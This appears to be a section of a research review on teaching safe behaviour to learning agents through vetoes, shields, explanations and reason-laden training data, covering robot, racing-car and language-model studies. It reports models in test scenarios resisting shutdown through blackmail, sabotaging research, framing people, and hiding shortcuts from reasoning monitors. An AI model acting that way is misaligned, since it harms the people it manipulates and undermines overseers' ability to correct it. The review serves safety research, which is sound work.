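In two of the five tasks, a puck had to reach a target without touching an obstacle. These tasks differed only in how quickly the puck could change speed. The quick puck could stop in a single step, and ordinary vetoes prevented catastrophes. The slow puck needed about 13 steps to stop from full speed, so ordinary vetoes often came too late. Ordinary vetoes also failed in the other three tasks, which involved a robot arm and a four-legged walker. Looking ahead almost eliminated catastrophes in both puck tasks and greatly reduced them in the other three.

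This is good evidence that imagination makes a better filter when harm takes several steps to arrive, but it is weaker evidence against vetoes in general. The overseers had labelled only contact with the obstacle as unsafe, so the blocker had no examples of moves that made contact unavoidable. An overseer who anticipated the collision, or a shield that works backwards from it, could have vetoed those moves in time. The imagining agents also received extra rewards for exploring and a different kind of penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the imagined rollouts. Both groups relied on collisions to train the blocker. The researchers started some runs near the obstacle and hid the collision penalty so that the agent would keep supplying examples.

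In the paper's main experiment, the penalty depended on the blocker's estimate of the danger. For the pucks, an estimate of 0.5 subtracted 0.5 points from the agent's reward, while an estimate of 0.95 subtracted 95. Xu and colleagues also ran a smaller test that is more informative about what the agents learned. They trained puck agents with the penalty set to zero, so that imagined rollouts could trigger a replacement action but never a loss of reward.

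An agent that knew nothing about the obstacle would run into it about a quarter of the time. With 100 points for reaching the target and −100 for a collision, its average return would be 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50. (This calculation makes sense only if the filter was off when the researchers measured returns, which would make this a switch-off test.) The agents without a penalty scored somewhat above 50 but never reached the best policy, and their results varied widely. Xu and colleagues attribute even this modest success to mistakes by the blocker, which let some real collisions through. The agents with a penalty learned to avoid the obstacle far more reliably. Imagined collisions protected both groups during training, but agents learned from them to keep away only when they were also penalized for them.

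## Experiments that tell the learner the reason

After a fall, real or imagined, the robot still has to work out whether the drop, the tape or the corner caused it. A person who knows could tell the robot. Researchers have tried this with agents in simulated worlds and with language models, and the learners that received reasons usually behaved better in unfamiliar situations. But none of these experiments compares vetoes with and without reasons, so the evidence about blocked agents is indirect.

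### Explanations the agent has to predict

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), Lampinen, Roy and colleagues trained agents on a puzzle with the same structure as the stairwell. The agent stands in a room with four objects and earns a reward for picking the odd one out. In the training rooms, one object differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn full reward by using any one of the three. In the test rooms, one object had the unusual colour, another the unusual shape and a third the unusual texture, so the agent's choice showed which rule it had learned.

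Some agents also trained on explanations. A program produced short sentences about the object in front of the agent, or about why its choice was right or wrong. Each agent's sentences mentioned only one of the three features. The agents had to predict the sentences as an extra task, using the same network that chose their actions. They did not receive the sentences as input, and they needed none in the test.

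Agents without explanations tended to go by colour, the easiest feature. More than 85% of the time, agents with explanations followed whichever feature they had learned to explain. Picking at random among the three odd objects would have matched that feature 33% of the time. Every agent received the same rewards, so the explanations settled a choice between rules that fitted all the training examples equally well, which no number of further vetoes could do at the stairwell.

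However, an explanation influences the agent whether or not it is true. In the training rooms, texture did not cause the reward any more than colour did, yet agents that were told about texture relied on texture. If a warehouse overseer mistakenly blamed the tape, the robot would probably learn to avoid tape.

The agent must also be able to learn what the words refer to. In the puzzle, colours and shapes came in new combinations from room to room, so an agent could learn that "green" described the colour and not the shape. But if a robot hears "drop" only at one stairwell, where there is always tape, it could predict the word perfectly by looking for tape. It would need to hear the word in other places, such as beside an untaped loading dock, or already know what it means.

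Lampinen and colleagues also tested what makes explanations work. Sentences drawn at random from other rooms gave no benefit, so the extra prediction task was not enough by itself. Sentences that fitted the room but ignored the agent's behavior helped less than sentences that responded to it. Giving the agent the explanations as input didn't help, probably because it could easily ignore them. A filter that only attached a message to each veto might therefore teach the agent little unless the agent also had to predict the message.

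In another experiment, the agents had to discover which one feature mattered in each episode, and it changed between episodes. For the first three trials, the agent had a wand that could change one object's colour, shape or texture. It could use the wand to create an odd one out, pick that object, and see whether it earned a reward of 1. In the fourth trial, the agent had no wand, and the right choice earned 10. Only agents trained with explanations learned to run these experiments. In the warehouse example, this would be like removing the tape in a simulator to see whether the robot still falls.

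These agents began with no knowledge of language and needed many repetitions of similar sentences. Nothing in the rooms was dangerous, and a wrong choice earned no reward. The experiment therefore shows that a stated reason can direct how an agent generalises, but not that it can make an agent avoid harm.

### A safety tag on a human judgment

In Lampinen and colleagues' puzzle, a program that knew the answer wrote the explanations. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) draws on reasons collected from people instead. Its task, unlike the puzzle, included a hazard: a simulated racing car had to cover as much track as possible without driving onto the grass.

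Their method, DROPJ, uses a world model of the track, as ReQueST did for its navigation task. A person drives inside the world model for about five minutes and deliberately visits unsafe states. The system then shows the person pairs of short clips from these imagined drives. The person says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which one is better. The answers become labels:

| First clip | Second clip | Which is better? | Label |
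|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Not asked | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | First | 0.75 |
| Safe | Safe | No preference | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Not asked | 0.5 |
| Safe | Safe | Second | 0.25 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Not asked | 0 |

A preference based on safety therefore gets the maximum weight of 1, and a preference for any other reason, such as a faster drive, gets 0.75. A reward model learns from these labels. It gives the two clips total rewards R₁ and R₂ and predicts that the person prefers the first with probability

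e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Training moves this probability towards the label. The probability matches a label of 0.75 when the first clip's total is log 3, or about 1.1 points, higher than the second's. It never quite reaches a label of 1, because even a gap of 3 points gives a probability of only 0.95. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between safe and unsafe clips after it has stopped widening the gap between fast and slow ones. The car then plans with the world model and the reward model, so it slows down when driving fast risks putting it on the grass.

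Kazantzidis and colleagues tested each method on ten drives without a filter. After 500 pairs of clips, the DROPJ car spent significantly less time on the grass than a car whose reward model learned from the same kind of preferences without safety tags. It also earned a significantly lower return, because it slowed down for bends. The tags added only about half a second to each answer. When a second person labelled the clips, the resulting car never touched the grass and earned a similar return.

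A harder version added potholes and other cars, and the person named the most serious hazard in each pair. The researchers could then set a weight for each hazard. With grass at 1 and potholes at 0.95, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. With the weights reversed, it avoided potholes but drove on the grass more often. When the weight for collisions with other cars was lowered, the car had more of them, and the impact often pushed it into a pothole.

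The reason in DROPJ is a tag, not a causal explanation. Even when the person names a hazard, the name only sets a number that the reward model learns from. If grass and potholes both have a weight of 1, they produce the same label. The reward model still has to learn which part of the picture made a clip unsafe.

This can go wrong when colours change. The car still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but much worse when they changed both. They suspect that the reward model had learned to associate grey with road and green with grass. If so, colour played the same role as the yellow tape at the stairwell. The tags did help when the researchers made the road narrower. The DROPJ car tried to stay on it even if it barely fitted.

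Wrong tags also do more damage than wrong preferences. When Kazantzidis and colleagues falsified 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the DROPJ car lost some return but stayed off the grass almost as well as before. When they falsified more than about 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, it no longer drove safely. An overseer who supplies reasons therefore needs to be especially accurate about dangerous cases.

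### Reasons from a shield

The procedure that computes a shield works out which actions lead to harm, so the shield already contains a causal account of each veto. But the result is usually a huge table of permitted actions, and a reader can't tell from it why an action was blocked. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) turns such a table into decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions.

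In their example, an agent at position 3 is moving towards an obstacle at position 7, and the shield has vetoed "keep the same speed". The first tree classifies the situation as critical, meaning that some actions are too risky, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. The second shows that only braking is allowed, because the distance is under 5 metres. The third shows that the vetoed action would have taken the agent to position 5, where it would hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

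This is much closer to the fourth standard, predicting the harm, than a safety tag is. It is also compact. For a simulated three-lane motorway, the shield's table has 232,216 entries, while the first tree has 57 nodes and the second about 45 on average. But the explanations are for human users, and Rieder and colleagues do not train the agent on them. They also have not yet tested whether people understand the explanations.

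In principle, an agent could learn to predict these explanations, as Lampinen and colleagues' agents did. The shield would supply a reason with every veto, with little extra work and without anyone having to fall. But the trees can describe danger only in terms of the features they are given. On a simulated frozen lake, these features included the agent's coordinates and its distance to the nearest hole. If a tree were given only coordinates, its explanation for the warehouse veto would be that the robot was in the north-east corner.

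### Language models that decline and say why

A language model, a program trained to predict text, already has much of the knowledge that Lampinen and colleagues' agents lacked, because its training text uses words like "blackmail" in many contexts. It may therefore be able to learn from a reason without thousands of repetitions, but it could also repeat the reason without acting on it.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. They used three fictional scenarios in which Claude works as an agent and can pursue its goal by unethical means. In one, Claude reads a company's email and learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the other two, it could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs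 on average.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which an AI declined to do the harmful thing. Misbehavior fell only to 15%, even though every transcript showed the right decision. They then produced new transcripts by instructing the AI, for example, to be open about uncertainty and to work within the rules, and removed the instructions before training. In these transcripts the AI was more likely to discuss its values and why the harmful option was wrong. Training on the best version of these transcripts cut misbehavior to about 3%.

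In a third dataset, a user who faced a dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to achieve a reasonable goal, asked the AI for advice, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer. The AI never faced the dilemma itself. The following table compares the results. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining a similar temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
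| Declining, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Declining, with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on other people's dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice data matched the results of training on the largest set of near-test cases, with about 1/28 as much text. The advice-trained model also scored best overall on misaligned behavior in an automated audit that covers a wider range of situations. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues report that training on near-test cases lowered the rates in the three scenarios without reducing misalignment in held-out audits. They saw the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-test cases, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

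Training a model to give advice and then testing whether it resists temptation is closer to a test on a new hazard than anything in the robot experiments. Blackmailing an engineer looks nothing like advising a user on a copyright dispute, but similar principles apply to both. However, the model's earlier training data presumably included blackmail. The advice training may have made it apply what it had already learned, whereas a robot behind a perfect filter may have learned nothing about falling.

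To make the advice data, Claude drafted and improved a user's question, wrote an answer, and then rewrote the answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped only the improvement to the question, misbehavior rose from about 1% to 2%, which is within the margin of error. When they skipped only the final rewrite of the answer, it rose to 19%, barely better than no training. The model that wrote the unrevised answers had already been told to follow the constitution, so the quality of the advice seems to matter a lot.

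### Documents that explain the rules

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the reasons for a behavior before examples of it. A model spec is a document that describes how a language model should behave, as Claude's constitution does. The method first trains a model on artificial documents that discuss the spec, then on conversations that demonstrate the behavior.

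The first experiment was a language-model version of the odd-one-out puzzle. Two copies of a small model were trained on the same conversations, which expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a general liking for affordable things or for American things. Before seeing the conversations, one copy was trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American values. After both stages of training, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. As with colour and texture, the explanation determined how the model generalised from identical examples.

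Li and colleagues then used the method against harmful behavior. Their spec explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. The demonstrations were short conversations, while the tests put the model in charge of company email, let it discover that it might be replaced, and gave it a chance to prevent this by causing harm. These were the rates of misbehavior in two models from the Qwen family:

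| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the demonstrations came close to the combined result alone.

The advantage may shrink with more data. When the researchers used as many as 80,000 demonstrations with written reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero misbehavior without the documents, so the test could no longer show whether the documents added anything. A reason may therefore mainly reduce the number of examples a model needs, which would still be valuable when the examples are catastrophes.

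### Better reasons or just better data

The transcripts with ethical reasoning may have worked for some other reason, because the instructions behind them also encouraged the AI to be open, follow rules and leave important decisions to people. In a sample transcript, the AI refuses to falsify records, says openly that the performance measure is unfair and looks for a proper way to raise the problem. A model that trains on this learns a better alternative as well as a reason. The drone that copied its supervisor's replacement actions was given no reason, but it also learned far more than the one that only received penalties.

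Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so the amount of data is not the explanation. But some changes that supplied no reasons also helped. When they added descriptions of unused software tools to ordinary safety training, the model improved faster on the test scenarios. Fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehavior. Many of these stories narrated a character's reasons, but the researchers say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

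The timing of training can also matter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tracked a model whose training data included a fixed share of documents about misaligned AI. The model's misalignment fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps of a later training stage, even though that share did not change. An extra stage of training could therefore account for some of the benefit of spec documents, but it can't explain the cheese result, because both copies had the same extra stage and still learned different values.

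Li and colleagues most directly tested whether reasons help more than other kinds of detail. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also included the values behind them, and the third had the rules split into many narrower ones to match the second's length. The models trained on the same amount of text for each spec.

Both longer specs reduced misbehavior compared with the bare rules. Explanations had a clearer advantage against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, this appeared in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the narrower rules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. So some of the benefit comes from the explanations, but much of it may come from saying more about what the rules require.

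For the warehouse robot, the narrower rules would list stairwells, loading docks and lift shafts, while the explanation would be that the robot falls wherever the floor ends. Both work equally well for the listed hazards, but the explanation should also help with unlisted ones, such as a conveyor belt that ends in mid-air, provided the robot can recognise that the floor ends there.

Lampinen and colleagues also used random sentences as a control, and these gave no benefit. Neither language-model study reports a similar control, such as training on the same refusals with irrelevant or mistaken reasons attached. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the drop from 15% to 3% comes from the reasons being correct.

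### Giving a reason and acting on it

A model can recognize a good reason against an action and still give it too little weight. Before the additional training, Claude sometimes observed that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and blackmailed the engineer anyway, because a shutdown would prevent it from pursuing its goal. After training on the advice data, it went through its options, rejected blackmail as manipulative, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision.

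The evidence that the second explanation reflects a real change is the fall in blackmail, not how well the explanation reads. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on explanations addressed to the user, with its separate internal reasoning switched off, so their results don't show whether the stated reasons produced the decision.

The same question arises when a model learns its constitution from documents, because it might memorise the text and behave as before. Kutasov and colleagues checked this by comparing models trained on different collections of documents. Models that recalled more facts about the constitution also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often. With a large collection that included fictional stories, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. This suggests that the models had done more than memorise, although 19% is still high.

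Later reinforcement learning, however, improved the models' recall of the constitution but not their answers to open questions. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, whereas a model that had fully learned why sabotage is wrong would behave the same under any name.

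Training that acts directly on the written reasoning can make this problem worse. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, which describes a small training run where such training made shortcuts less openly discussed but no less common.

The effect of the constitution documents lasted through further training. Kutasov and colleagues continued to train several versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning, and those already trained on the documents remained better behaved than the others. The Pong agent, by contrast, repeatedly forgot its penalties as it learned to play better. But the Claude models' later training was aimed at harmlessness, so it reinforced the documents' effect rather than working against it.

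### Lessons kept outside the agent

In these language-model training studies, the model learns from text in which an AI has already made the right choice, and no action is vetoed. The studies compare examples that include reasons with examples that don't. They don't test whether a reason would improve learning from a veto in the same way.

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does use a filter. Its agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, and a second, smaller model, called the guard, judges whether the agent's actions are safe. The agent's network never changes, but after each task the system turns the record of what happened into general lessons for later tasks. It stores these as written instructions, memories, procedures and permission rules, and leaves out details such as the task's name so that the lessons apply more widely. The guard also retrains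 periodically on its past judgments, with a larger penalty for passing a dangerous action than for raising a false alarm.

The system draws these lessons from vetoes and from feedback after each task on whether the outcome was safe and whether the agent completed the task. The guard misses some dangerous actions, so some of this feedback comes from harm that happened in the test environment. The full system still had unsafe outcomes in 14% of 1,024 tasks, or about 140, compared with 28% for a fixed version with the same starting instructions and guard.

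The researchers then stopped all updates and tested the system on 300 new tasks, 200 of which came from four scenarios that had not appeared during learning.

| Protection | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 18.7% |
| Fixed guard only | 24.3% | 23.0% |
| Stored lessons, guard not retrained | 7.7% | 80.0% |
| Stored lessons, guard retrained on 512 tasks | 7.7% | 81.3% |
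| Stored lessons, guard retrained on 1,024 tasks | 5.7% | 80.7% |

The stored lessons made the agent safer and much more useful than the guard alone did. People can also read them, so an engineer who found a mistaken lesson about dark mats could correct it directly, which they couldn't do if the lesson were spread across the weights of a neural network.

But the agent by itself would fail a switch-off test. Its network is the same as before the first task, so without the guard and the stored lessons it would return to unsafe outcomes in about three quarters of tasks. A more interesting test would remove only the guard, to see whether the agent proposes fewer dangerous actions when it can read the lessons. Cheng and colleagues kept a guard on in every version that had the lessons.
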